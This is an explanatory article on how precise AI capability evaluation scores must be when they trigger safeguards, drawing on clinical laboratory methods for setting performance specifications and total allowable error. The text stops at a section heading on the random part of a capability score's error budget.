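# How Precise an AI Capability Evaluation Must Be When Its Score Triggers Safeguards

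## What does it mean to derive precision from use?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Its score is usually the share of tasks the model completes, such as repairing faulty programs or answering questions about laboratory procedures. Developers run these evaluations partly to decide how much protection a model needs. When they judge a model capable enough to be dangerous, they add safeguards against misuse, theft or loss of control, such as filters on harmful requests or tighter security around the files that contain the model.

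A score that triggers safeguards is a measurement with some error, and how small that error must be depends on the decision that follows from the score. Clinical laboratories have spent decades deriving numerical limits on error from the decisions doctors make with test results. Such limits are established practice in medicine, although specialists have not yet agreed on one method for deriving them from decisions. Applying this approach to AI evaluations is still largely a proposal.

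### How a score triggers safeguards

Developers often tie safeguards to evaluations through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use. The level of ability in the "if" clause is a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish it from a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

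Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025 under such commitments. In some cases tests had set off early-warning alerts, and in others the developer could not rule out that further testing would show that the model was over a threshold.

Most thresholds are descriptions in words rather than numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with numerical scores. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. A single score with a single cut-off is therefore simpler than most current practice. It is also the plainest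 case of a problem that arises wherever a score counts as evidence, because a model can score on one side of the cut-off when its capability is on the other.

### True score, bias and imprecision

A hypothetical evaluation has 200 independent tasks, each of which a model either passes or fails. The developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if its true score is 60% or more, so 60% is the threshold, the value at which the decision changes. Nobody can observe the true score, so the developer applies the safeguards when the measured score reaches a trigger, also set at 60%, or 120 of the 200 tasks.

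The true score is the score that the model would get if the same evaluation ran on unlimited tasks of the same kind, without error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The true score is the model's average over that population. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for safeguards, because a person who misuses a model will bring their own tasks.

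A measured score can miss the true score in two ways. The first is bias, a systematic difference between the average result and the true value. If a grading program wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, a model with a true score of 63% will average about 57%, and repeating the test will not correct the error. Poor elicitation also makes a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budget or training to get a model to show its full ability.

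Imprecision is the random scatter of results around their average when someone repeats a measurement. AI evaluation scores scatter because a fresh set of tasks may happen to be easier or harder, and because the model may answer the same task differently on another attempt. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for evaluation statistics, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

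The standard error is the typical size of this random error, and for pass-or-fail tasks it follows from the number of tasks and the true score. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the model passes a share p of all such tasks, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

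With a true score of 60% and 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the evaluation were repeated many times with fresh tasks, roughly two thirds of the scores would be within 3.5 points of the true score and about 95% within 7 points. A model whose true score is exactly at the 60% threshold could easily score 55% or 65%.

The formula holds only if the tasks are independent, and real tasks often come in groups of similar ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this using school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. A model that fails one variant tends to fail the others from the same template, so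 the extra variants add little information. Miller found the same effect in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the one from the simple formula. The 200 tasks in the hypothetical evaluation are assumed to be independent, but a developer with real tasks would have to check.

### Distance from the threshold

Suppose now that the evaluation has no bias and the model's true score is 63%, so it needs the safeguards. The standard error at 63% is 3.4 points, which puts the 60% trigger 3 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.88, standard errors below the true score. Averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and about 19% of that distribution lies more than 0.88 standard errors below its centre. The model would therefore score under 60% and go without the safeguards nearly one time in five.

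By contrast, a model with a true score of 70% has about a 0.1% chance of scoring below the trigger, which is 10 points, or 3.1 standard errors, below its true score. The test, the number of tasks and the trigger are unchanged, and the standard error is almost the same.

A miss leaves a model that is over the threshold without safeguards, and a false alarm imposes safeguards on a model that is below it. For instance, a model with a true score of 57% would reach the trigger by luck about 20% of the time.

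One rule covers every case. Write d for the distance between the true score and the threshold. If the trigger sits at the threshold and the score is unbiased, then, under the normal approximation,

chance of a wrong classification = Φ( −d / standard error )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Neither the distance nor the standard error settles the matter alone; only their ratio counts. At a ratio of 0 the chance is 50%, at 1 it is 16%, at 2 it is 2.3% and at 3 it is 0.1%. For the hypothetical evaluation this gives:

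| True score | Standard error (points) | Distance ÷ standard error | Chance of wrong classification | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.2% | False alarm |
| 57% | 3.5 | 0.86 | 20% | False alarm |
| 59% | 3.5 | 0.29 | 39% | False alarm |
| 61% | 3.4 | 0.29 | 39% | Miss |
| 63% | 3.4 | 0.88 | 19% | Miss |
| 65% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 7% | Miss |
| 70% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1% | Miss |

The bell curve is an approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that passes every task gets a standard error of zero, even though its true score is still uncertain. The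 approximation is better around 60%. For the model at 63%, an exact calculation puts the chance of a miss at about 17% if 120 passes are enough to trigger the safeguards and about 21% if 121 are needed, so 19% is a reasonable round figure.

The rule gives the chance of each result for a given true score, but not the probability that a model which scored 58% is really over the threshold. That probability also depends on how capable such models tend to be. This limitation matters little when planning an evaluation, because a developer can try different true scores before any testing and see how often the procedure would go wrong.

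### Why "as precise as possible" is not a requirement

Precision costs money, mostly because good tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a test of contract understanding whose 510 annotated documents cost an estimated $2 million. If the developer quadruples the hypothetical evaluation to 800 tasks, the standard error halves. For the model at 70%, the chance of a miss drops from 0.1% to almost zero, which could hardly justify 600 more tasks. For the model at 63%, it drops from 19% to about 4%, which might well justify them. For a model at 61%, it drops from 39% to 28%, so even after paying for the extra tasks, the developer has a result that is not much better than a guess.

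So a standard error of 3.5 points is harmless for a model far from the threshold, but it can determine whether safeguards are triggered for a model nearby. If the requirement is only to be "as precise as possible", a developer can't tell when to stop adding tasks or whether an affordable evaluation is too weak for its purpose. A usable requirement has to start from that purpose. A score that switches safeguards on and off needs to be more precise than one that only tracks progress from one model version to the next.

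It also has to set how often each mistake may happen, and the two rates can differ. A miss can expose the public to a dangerous model, while a false alarm creates work for the developer and may make the model less useful. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that action against suspicious users can inadvertently hinder beneficial safety research. A developer might reasonably tolerate far more false alarms than misses. The usual 95% confidence interval does not reflect that preference, because it treats errors in both directions alike.

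The developer also has to name the smallest difference that matters, which is the distance from the threshold at which a wrong classification becomes a serious mistake. This is necessary because no finite evaluation can make both misses and false alarms rare for models very close to the threshold. If the trigger is set at the threshold, the chance of a wrong classification approaches 50% as a model's true score approaches the threshold, however many tasks there are. A lower trigger makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. With 200 tasks and a trigger at 54%, a model exactly on the threshold would be missed less than 5% of the time, but a model at 57% would set off a false alarm about 80% of the time. Doctors make a similar judgement about how far from a cut-off an error becomes serious when they use HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels over recent months, to diagnose diabetes.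 The usual cut-off is 6.5%, and overlooking diabetes in a patient at 6.6% does less harm than overlooking it at 7.2%, where treatment is more likely to help.

This is probably the hardest part of a requirement to supply for AI. Statistics can show how reliably an evaluation separates 60% from 65%, but not whether a model that scores five points higher is noticeably more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues tried to connect benchmark scores and similar indicators to expected harm. They could build an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks using assumed values, but found too little evidence to support any numerical minimum for biological weapons.

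Clinical laboratories have had to face these questions because they run the same tests on very large numbers of patients, and doctors act on many of the results at fixed cut-offs. An error near a cut-off can lead to the wrong treatment, while better instruments and more repeat tests take money from other care. Laboratories therefore need a numerical statement of how good a measurement must be for its use, which they call an analytical performance specification, or performance specification for short. One test can have several. *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015), the consensus statement from a 2014 conference in Milan, gives the example of blood glucose, which could have one specification for critical care and another for self-monitoring by people with type 1 diabetes.

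## How do clinical laboratories decide how good a test must be?

Laboratories started with rules of thumb. In 1963 D. B. Tonks, who had studied the accuracy of 170 Canadian laboratories, proposed that a test's error should not exceed a quarter of the width of its reference interval, the range that covers about 95% of healthy people. A common reference interval for sodium in blood plasma is 135 to 145 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), so the rule allows an error of 2.5 mmol/L. Any laboratory could calculate this limit, which did not depend on how well existing instruments performed. But a reference interval is wide partly because healthy people differ, and those differences are irrelevant when a doctor wants to know whether one patient's level has changed since last month.

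In 1970, Cotlove, Harris and Williams separated the natural variation within each person from measurement error. Fraser's essay *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications*, from a 1998 talk, credits them with proposing that a test's imprecision should be less than half the average within-person variation. A College of American Pathologists conference formally accepted this approach in 1976, according to *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data* (Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues, 2024).

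By the late 1990s laboratories had a great many published recommendations and no agreed way to choose among them. An attempt to write an international standard had also run into controversy. In April 1999 more than 100 specialists from 27 countries met in Stockholm, where they ranked the existing methods in five levels. The draft text, in Westgard QC's *1999 Stockholm Consensus Statement* (1999), gives them in this order:

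1. the effect of a test's performance on clinical outcomes in specific settings;
2. its effect on clinical decisions in general, judged from biological variation (2a) or from clinicians' opinions (2b);
3. published recommendations from professional bodies or expert groups;
4. goals set by regulators or by organisers of external quality assessment, in which many laboratories measure the same samples and an organiser compares their results;
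5. the current state of the art.

Laboratories were to prefer the higher levels where these were available and suited the purpose.

Few researchers had studied how a test's performance affects patients, and the ranking could not make up for that lack of evidence. Many external quality assessment schemes went on judging laboratories by the state of the art. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* reports that the share of schemes using the state of the art fell from 56% in 1996 to 38% in 2017, while the share using biological variation rose from 19% to 42%. These figures come from two surveys that may not have covered the same schemes, so the change is only a rough guide to Stockholm's influence.

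Another weakness of levels 3 and 4 was that they identified who issued a number but not how it was worked out. Jones, Bell and colleagues point out in *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications* (2024) that expert recommendations always rest, directly or indirectly, on outcomes, biological variation or the state of the art. Participants at the 2014 Milan conference, convened by the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, kept only these three foundations. They also wanted laboratories to choose a method that suits the substance being measured and check the quality of the data behind it.

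### The three Milan models

The consensus statement defines the models as follows:

- Model 1 uses the effect of a test's performance on clinical outcomes. Model 1a relies on direct studies of those outcomes. Model 1b relies on indirect studies of how performance changes classifications or decisions, and thereby the probability of outcomes, for example through simulation or decision analysis.
- Model 2 uses the components of biological variation in the substance.
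- Model 3 uses the state of the art, meaning the highest level of performance that is technically achievable.

#### Clinical outcomes

Doctors order tests to improve patients' health, so under model 1 an error matters to the extent that it harms patients. A direct study would randomly assign patients to a more precise or a less precise version of the same test and compare their health afterwards. No such trial exists yet. A test result affects health only through a doctor's decision and the treatment that follows, so the effect of a few percentage points of extra imprecision on patients' health would be hard to detect.

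Indirect studies are easier than direct ones. Researchers can estimate how many patients an error would put in the wrong category, or ask doctors how large a change in a result would lead them to alter treatment. *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine* (Panteghini, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2017) gives three conditions under which direct studies are unnecessary. The decisions that follow from the result must be well defined, there must be good evidence that the test classifies the relevant patients accurately, and the consequences of right and wrong classification must be known.

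Their example is HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar. In a large trial of diabetes treatment, patients with poor control had values above 64 millimoles per mole (mmol/mol), and those with good control had values below 53. A patient exactly halfway between these limits has a value of 58.5. If the measurement error can exceed 5.5 in either direction, it could put this patient in either group. The largest tolerable error is therefore 5.5 ÷ 58.5, or 9.4%. In this example, the gap between good and poor control is the smallest difference that matters.

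This model is the most closely connected to what patients need, but its limits depend on someone's judgement of how many wrong classifications are acceptable. Doctors' opinions are also an uncertain guide, because their experience comes from the tests they already use. In one survey that Jones and colleagues cite, doctors often treated a change in HbA1c as clinically significant when it was within the test's own imprecision. Published outcome-based limits for the imprecision of HbA1c tests vary widely, from 2% to 9%, even though the test's uses are well established.

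#### Biological variation

A healthy person's results differ from day to day even when the measurement is nearly perfect. Fraser gives results for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, in four apparently healthy people over six days. One person's values ranged from 80 to 86 micromoles per litre and another's from 120 to 130. Each person's level fluctuates around a set point, and set points differ between people. Specialists express the variation within a person and the variation between people as coefficients of variation (CVs), which are percentages of the average value. Model 2 requires measurement error to be small compared with both.

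The usual limit for imprecision is meant for monitoring a patient over time:

imprecision ≤ 0.5 × within-person variation

When sources of scatter are independent, their squares add. If the within-person variation is 1 unit and the imprecision is half a unit, the scatter in the patient's results is √(1² + 0.5²) = √1.25, or about 1.118 units. At this limit, the patient's results scatter about 12% more than they would with a perfect instrument. Harris, who worked out the statistics in 1979, considered this increase reasonable.

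The usual limit for bias concerns diagnosis by comparison with a reference interval:

bias ≤ 0.25 × √( within-person variation² + between-person variation² )

Laboratories in the same region can share one reference interval only if none of them measures much higher or lower than the others. Without bias, about 2.5% of healthy people have results above the upper end of the interval. The largest upward bias the formula allows raises this share to 4.4%. Gowans and colleagues, who proposed the formula in 1988, considered up to 4.6% acceptable because a reference interval estimated from only 120 people is already uncertain by about that much.

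Fraser and others later added a stricter level for tests that easily meet these limits and a looser one for tests that cannot:

| Level | Imprecision, as a multiple of within-person variation | Scatter added to a patient's results | Bias, as a multiple of combined variation | Healthy people beyond the reference limit on the side of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.25 | 3% | 0.125 | 3.3% |
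| Desirable | 0.50 | 12% | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 25% | 0.375 | 5.7% |

For calcium in blood, Sandberg and colleagues give a within-person variation of 1.8% and a between-person variation of 2.7%. The desirable limits are then 0.9% for imprecision and 0.25 × √(1.8² + 2.7²), or 0.8%, for bias.

This method works for most substances with a stable concentration, whether or not anyone has studied outcomes. The European federation runs a database that calculates the limits automatically, and by 2024 it had pooled estimates of biological variation for 185 substances. Its staff grade each underlying study against a 14-item checklist, because errors in the estimates carry over into the limits. Even pooled estimates can be imprecise. For calcium, the 95% confidence interval for between-person variation runs from 1.1% to 5.0%, and across that range the bias limit would move from about 0.5%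 to 1.3%.

A more basic objection is that the formulas don't account for what a doctor does with the result. Sandberg and colleagues call the 12% arbitrary and suspect that the factor of 0.5 was chosen because it was a "nice and easy" number. They also note that the bias limit comes from an expert opinion about how many healthy people may fall outside the interval, which makes it closer to model 1b than to a purely biological rule. The bias limit is also valid only when there is almost no imprecision, so a laboratory that adds the bias and imprecision limits allows too much error.

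#### State of the art

Model 3 bases the limit on what existing methods achieve. This is practical because external quality assessment schemes already collect the results, and laboratories know the standard is achievable. *Criteria for assigning laboratory measurands to models for analytical performance specifications* (Ceriotti, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, 2017) ranks it as the least preferred model, because what is technically achievable may have no relation to what patients need. Depending on the purpose, even the best available test may be too poor, or an ordinary one may be far better than necessary.

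Specialists have not agreed on how to turn the state of the art into a number either. Jones and colleagues describe one approach that sets the standard by the best routine methods and another that sets it by what, say, 80% of laboratories can achieve. The first would push most laboratories to improve, while the second would mainly expose the weakest. Only the first fits the Milan definition of the state of the art as the highest achievable performance.

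### Matching tests to models

Ceriotti and colleagues proposed a sequence of questions for choosing among the models. Model 1 applies if a test is central to a specific medical decision and doctors interpret it against established thresholds. HbA1c qualifies because doctors use fixed values to diagnose diabetes and adjust its treatment. Ideally the measurement is also standardised, so that a threshold means the same on any laboratory's instrument.

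A test without such a central role belongs with model 2 if the body holds the substance steady. Hormones keep plasma sodium within a narrow range and the kidneys control plasma creatinine, so both tests fit this model. The kidneys keep blood sodium stable by changing how much sodium they excrete, so the level in urine swings with diet and water intake. Urine sodium therefore belongs with model 3, since it has neither a decisive threshold nor a steady level. Tests are also placed in model 3 temporarily while researchers gather better evidence.

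The resulting limits differ greatly. *Performance specifications for measurement uncertainty of common biochemical measurands* lists desirable values of 3.00% for HbA1c, 2.20% for plasma creatinine and 0.27% for plasma sodium. These figures limit the typical size of the error that remains after correction for bias, whereas the earlier 9.4% for HbA1c was the largest tolerable error in a single result. For sodium, 0.27% is less than 0.4 mmol/L, while Tonks's rule would have allowed an error of 2.5 mmol/L. The sodium limit is so strict because it was calculated from the variation in a healthy person's sodium, which is very small. The calculation did not use any studies of patients.

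The model for a substance can depend on how doctors use the test. Ceriotti and colleagues put haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, under model 1 for decisions about anaemia or transfusion, but allow model 2 for monitoring a patient. Experts can also disagree about the same test. Ceriotti's group gives C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as an example of model 1 when doctors use it to tell bacterial from viral infections, but it is under model 3 in the list with the 3.00% limit for HbA1c.

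By these criteria, an AI evaluation whose score triggers safeguards would belong with model 1, because a decision depends on whether the score crosses a threshold. But its measurements would often not be standardised, because 60% on one developer's tasks might not represent the same ability as 60% on another's.

### Is Milan a hierarchy?

The 2015 consensus statement says that "the hierarchy is simplified and represented by three different models", so a reader could reasonably conclude that Milan had shortened the Stockholm ranking and kept the principle. *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, a set of recommendations from two Croatian professional bodies, takes this view and says that Milan defined "a hierarchy of models".

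Yet in 2017 Panteghini and colleagues, several of whom had written the statement, explained that the models use different principles and "do not necessarily constitute a hierarchy". In later papers, members of the same group call the models non-hierarchical outright.

The difference matters when two models give different answers for one test. If a weak simulation study supports an imprecision limit of 5% while excellent data on biological variation support 2%, a strict hierarchy favours 5% because it ranks outcome-based models above biological variation. Without a hierarchy, the laboratory has to judge which model suits the test and which evidence is better. For fasting blood glucose, however, Panteghini and colleagues report that models 1b and 2 gave similar limits.

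Ceriotti and colleagues still rank models 1 and 2 above model 3, and Jones and colleagues describe outcomes as in principle the gold standard. But they reject the idea that any outcome study, however poor, must override good biological data. Their view seems the better reading of the Milan conference, given how much it emphasized the quality of evidence.

### One model or all the evidence?

Assigning each test to a single model makes it clear where the limit came from. Jones and colleagues accept that the final number may come from one model, but argue that experts should first examine the information from all three. Ceriotti and Sandberg helped write both this paper and the earlier scheme for assigning tests, so the proposal is largely a revision by people who developed the original.

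Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, illustrate the argument. The scheme for assigning tests puts them under model 1. But their levels vary by 19.7% within a person, while Jones and colleagues cite a measurement imprecision below 3.5% across a whole country's laboratories. The measurement therefore adds less than 2% to the scatter in a patient's results. Halving the imprecision would reduce the total scatter only from about 20.0% to 19.8%, while averaging samples from two different days would reduce it to about 14%. If an outcome study appeared to show that patients needed a more precise triglyceride test, the study would probably be wrong, or the remedy would be to take more samples.

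Existing technology also limits how precise a test can be. When patients have too much sodium in their blood, doctors try to lower it by no more than 0.5 mmol/L an hour, or about 0.3%, because a faster fall can make the brain swell. The protocol that Jones and colleagues discuss calls for a test every six hours. If new research showed that hourly checks were safer, laboratories could not provide useful ones, because current tests have an imprecision of about 0.5%, which is larger than the hourly change doctors would be looking for.

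Jones and colleagues derive two boundary conditions from such cases: a test need not be more precise than biological variation requires, and a specification for routine use should be achievable with current methods. The triglyceride calculation strongly supports the first condition, at least where the estimate of within-person variation is sound. The second is more debatable. It helps a laboratory that must choose among existing instruments, but it is not based on what patients need, and a limit relaxed to suit the instruments could hide that need. Weighing all the evidence also requires more judgement than applying a single model, so two expert groups could set different limits from the same data.

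### Goals and requirements

Part of the disagreement comes from using one term for two things. An aspirational goal is the performance laboratories would like to have, even if no instrument can yet deliver it. An achievable requirement is the performance they must deliver now. The two are far apart for plasma sodium, where routine tests generally fail even the minimum level for imprecision under model 2. A regulator that enforced this limit would fail nearly every laboratory, but a manufacturer could reasonably adopt it as a target for its next instrument. Jones and colleagues add that clinical studies should examine whether a better sodium test would bring any benefit, because the biological formula alone cannot establish this.

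For this reason they want every specification to come with a statement of its setting, the property it limits (such as bias or imprecision) and its aim. A regulator usually sets wide limits to catch only severe failures, while a scheme that aims to raise standards will use tighter ones.

The distinction became contentious at a meeting in Prague in October 2023, which its organisers intended as a move from the Milan models to practical recommendations. Westgard (2024), in *So long, Specifications! Gear up for Goals*, quotes a paper from the meeting that suggested reserving the word "specifications" for requirements that current methods can meet. Limits from model 3 would always qualify under that rule, while limits from clinical outcomes or biological variation would qualify only if current instruments could meet them. The change would spare laboratories from standards they cannot meet, but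 a test could then satisfy its specification and still be too imprecise for the decision that depends on it.

A second Prague workshop, in 2025, dealt only with model 1b. *Model 1b analytical performance specifications*, the report on the workshop by Horvath, Sandberg and colleagues, notes that specialists are still debating how best to set specifications and which model suits which test. Model 1b still has no generally accepted procedure for turning the consequences of a wrong decision into a numerical limit.

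## How much total error can a test be allowed?

A doctor usually sees one result from one blood sample. If that result is 6% too high, it makes no difference to the patient whether the instrument always reads high or happened to read high that morning. Separate limits for bias and imprecision, such as those based on biological variation, do not specify how far off a single result may be. Total allowable error sets that limit as one number, the largest combined bias and random error that a result may contain and still be fit for use.

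### One result, one budget

Westgard, Carey and Wold introduced the idea of total error in 1974. Reference laboratories measured each sample several times and could estimate bias and imprecision separately, but clinical laboratories normally measured a sample once, so the result a doctor received combined both kinds of error.

James Westgard (2022) writes in *Perspectives on Analytical Quality (Part 1)* that he argued for a total-error goal at the 1976 conference of the College of American Pathologists, but the participants set goals only for imprecision. Many of them assumed that a laboratory could deal with bias by defining its own normal range. Laboratories at the time typically compared two methods by their correlation coefficient, which is a poor check for bias because it can be perfect even if one method always reads 10% higher than the other. Total error caught on later, as external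 quality assessment schemes spread. These schemes generally allowed one measurement of each sample, so a laboratory's reported value contained both its bias and its random error.

The formula is

total error = |bias| + z × imprecision

The vertical bars mean that the sign of the bias does not count. The multiplier z determines what share of results the total is meant to cover. With z = 1.65, the total covers 95% of results on one side, so if an instrument reads high on average, only 5% of its results will exceed the true value by more than the total error. With z = 1.96, 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and 2.5% lies beyond that range on each side.

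The right multiplier depends on the bias. If the bias is as large as the imprecision, nearly all excessive errors are in the same direction, and 1.65 is enough for 95% coverage. If there is no bias, 1.65 leaves 5% at each end and covers only 90%. This is why Oosterhuis and Coskun (2018), in *Sigma metrics in laboratory medicine revisited*, describe 1.65 as the factor for 90% probability, while others associate it with 95%.

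A laboratory calculates its total error from its measured bias and imprecision, and compares the result with the total allowable error. That limit has to come from outside the formula, from a source such as clinical need, biological variation or a regulator.

### The limits for LDL cholesterol

LDL cholesterol is the cholesterol carried by low-density lipoproteins, and doctors use it to decide who needs treatment to prevent heart disease. An expert panel of the US National Cholesterol Education Program allowed a bias of up to 4% and an imprecision of up to 4%. With 1.96 rounded to 2, the total is

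4% + 2 × 4% = 12%

With a multiplier of 1.65, the limit would be 10.6%. Cao, Donato and colleagues (2024), in *ADLM guidance document on the measurement and reporting of lipids and lipoproteins*, still recommend these limits as a minimum. They report that the panel considered both what patients needed and what laboratories could achieve, so the 12% limit is based partly on what was achievable. For a patient whose true level is 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it allows any result from 88 to 112.

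A test can meet the limit on total error while failing the separate limit on bias or imprecision. *Simultaneous point‐of‐care testing of blood lipid profile and glucose* describes a portable analyser whose total cholesterol results had a bias of −0.4% and an imprecision of 3.6%. The imprecision was over the programme's 3% limit, but the reported total error of 6.6% was under the 8.9% allowed. The researchers had let the negative bias reduce the total error. The formula requires ignoring the sign, which gives about 7.5% and still passes.

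When a doctor uses a cut-off, two instruments with the same total error can produce different kinds of mistake, depending on how much of the error is bias and how much is imprecision. Suppose that the cut-off for LDL cholesterol is 100 mg/dL and two instruments each have a total error of 12%. One has a bias of +4% and an imprecision of 4%, and the other has no bias and an imprecision of 6%. A patient with a true level of 95 would get a false alarm, a result over 100, about 38% of the time from the biased instrument and 19% of the time from the unbiased one. A patient at 105 would be missed, with a result under 100, only about 1% of the time by the biased instrument and 21% of the time by the unbiased one.

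In *Reducing Lipid Panel Error Allowances*, Cole and colleagues modelled how often test errors within the US limits would put patients in the wrong risk group. Up to 10% of cases were misclassified when the groups ranged from under 70 mg/dL to over 190 mg/dL. Cole and colleagues proposed lowering the limits on bias and imprecision to 3% each, which most current methods can achieve. In the model, this modestly reduced misclassification, and reducing bias helped more than reducing imprecision.

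A simple calculation also suggests that reducing bias helps more than reducing imprecision. If there are equally many patients at every level near a cut-off, the number whose results fall on the wrong side is proportional to the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. With 4% bias and 4% imprecision, that average is about 4.7%. Cutting the bias to 3% lowers it to 4.0%, while cutting the imprecision to 3% lowers it only to 4.3%. Bias shifts every result in the same direction, whereas random errors add to the bias in some patients and partly offset it in others.

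Neither the model nor the calculation shows how many patients would be harmed. The study shows that a limit can become outdated. The US panel was considering decisions at 100 and 190 mg/dL, but European guidelines now set treatment goals below 70 mg/dL for high-risk patients and below 55 mg/dL for very-high-risk patients.

### The objection to adding two maximums

Most disputes about total allowable error concern one way of setting it. In 1993 Fraser and Hyltoft Petersen took the usual biological-variation limits and added them together:

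total allowable error = bias limit + 1.65 × imprecision limit

They intended it for external quality assessment, but laboratories used it much more widely. Oosterhuis (2017), in *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*, objects that the two terms are mutually exclusive, because each limit assumes that the other error is absent. A test that reaches both limits will put more patients outside the intended range than either limit was meant to permit.

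For calcium, the limits of 0.8% for bias and 0.9% for imprecision give a total of 0.8 + 1.65 × 0.9, or 2.3%. At a laboratory exactly at both limits, about 5% of healthy people will have results above the upper end of the reference interval, slightly more than the 4.6% that Gowans and colleagues accepted. But a single total allows a laboratory more of one error if it has less of the other. A laboratory with almost no imprecision could have a bias of 2.3%, nearly three times the bias limit, and still pass. Roughly one healthy person in ten would then have a result above the interval.

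Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues (2018), in *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*, give a starker example for creatine kinase, an enzyme found in muscle. The conventional formula allows a total error of 30%, whatever the mix of bias and imprecision. A model that accounts for the patient's own variation allows 7.5% if the error is all bias and 18.8% if it is all imprecision. The two are not strictly comparable, because the conventional formula also includes variation between people. Even so, the example shows why the formula is hard to repair. Once biological variation is in the model, the permissible total depends on the mix, so no single number is right for every laboratory.

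Another problem is that the formula adds a limit meant for diagnosis to one meant for monitoring, and the sum is not clearly a requirement for either use.

### Correcting bias instead of budgeting for it

Metrologists, who specialise in the science of measurement, prefer to state a measurement uncertainty. They look for bias by measuring a reference material with an accepted value, and recalibrate the instrument to remove what they find. The correction is never exact, so they combine its uncertainty with the imprecision by adding squares:

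measurement uncertainty = √( imprecision² + uncertainty of the bias correction² )

Doubling the combined uncertainty gives a range that should contain the value being measured with about 95% probability. For example, an LDL test with a known bias of 4% and an imprecision of 4% has a total error of 12%. If the laboratory can correct the bias to within a standard uncertainty of 1%, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1%, which doubles to about 8.2%.

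Total error also differs from measurement uncertainty in that it starts from the true value and gives the range in which results should fall. Nobody knows the true value of a patient's sample, so measurement uncertainty starts from the result and gives the range in which the true value probably lies.

The European laboratory federation favours measurement uncertainty and discourages the 1993 formula. It limits the doubled uncertainty to the within-person variation, which for calcium is 1.8%, compared with 2.3% under the 1993 formula. *Performance specifications for measurement uncertainty of common biochemical measurands* gives almost the same limit for calcium, 0.91% before doubling. According to Sten Westgard, some people at the 2023 Prague meeting demanded the removal of every total-error limit from the federation's database.

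Advocates of total error have three main replies. One is that critics have attacked the wrong formula. James Westgard points out that his 1974 model adds the bias and imprecision that a laboratory has observed. He says the formula with the two maximums is a European method for setting goals, which he did not devise. This reply is correct but limited. Oosterhuis's objection does not apply to adding observed errors, and a laboratory can compare the sum with a limit based on clinical need.

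Another reply is that bias persists whatever the theory recommends. Westgard and Westgard note in *Theory versus Practice in Analytical Quality Specifications* (2024) that the federation itself still considers bias limits appropriate for laboratories that use total error. A laboratory may not know about a bias, or may lack a good reference material to correct it, but the bias still affects its patients.

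The remaining reply is that total allowable error is practical. *The Main Meaning of Milan* (Sten Westgard, 2014) compares it to a speed limit, which reduces many considerations about the road and the traffic to one usable number. In an Italian survey that Westgard and Westgard cite, 47% of the laboratories that had used performance specifications had applied them to total error and 18% to measurement uncertainty, while 73% of all respondents had never calculated an uncertainty. Popularity is weak evidence of merit, though, and the survey report attributes the rarity of uncertainty calculations to how few Italian laboratories had the accreditation that requires them.

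Oosterhuis and colleagues, including Sten Westgard, concluded that total error and measurement uncertainty complement each other. Total error suits quality control, where the sample has a target value and the laboratory can calculate how far off its result was. Measurement uncertainty suits patients' results, which have no target value. This division is sensible, but bias and imprecision still need to be reported separately, because a laboratory reduces them by different means and they cause different mistakes.

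Whether an error counts as bias can depend on over how long a period the laboratory measures it. Oosterhuis gives the example of recalibration. If a recalibration shifts an instrument upwards, every result that day is too high, and the error looks like bias. Over many months, recalibrations shift the instrument both up and down, and the errors look like random scatter.

### The error budget of a capability score

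AI evaluation has no established equivalent of total allowable error, but a developer could draw up the same kind of budget. In the hypothetical evaluation with 200 tasks and both threshold and trigger at 60%, random error can come from the choice of tasks, variation between runs of the model, and noise in the grading. Systematic error can come from biased grading or incomplete elicitation, among other causes.

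#### The random part

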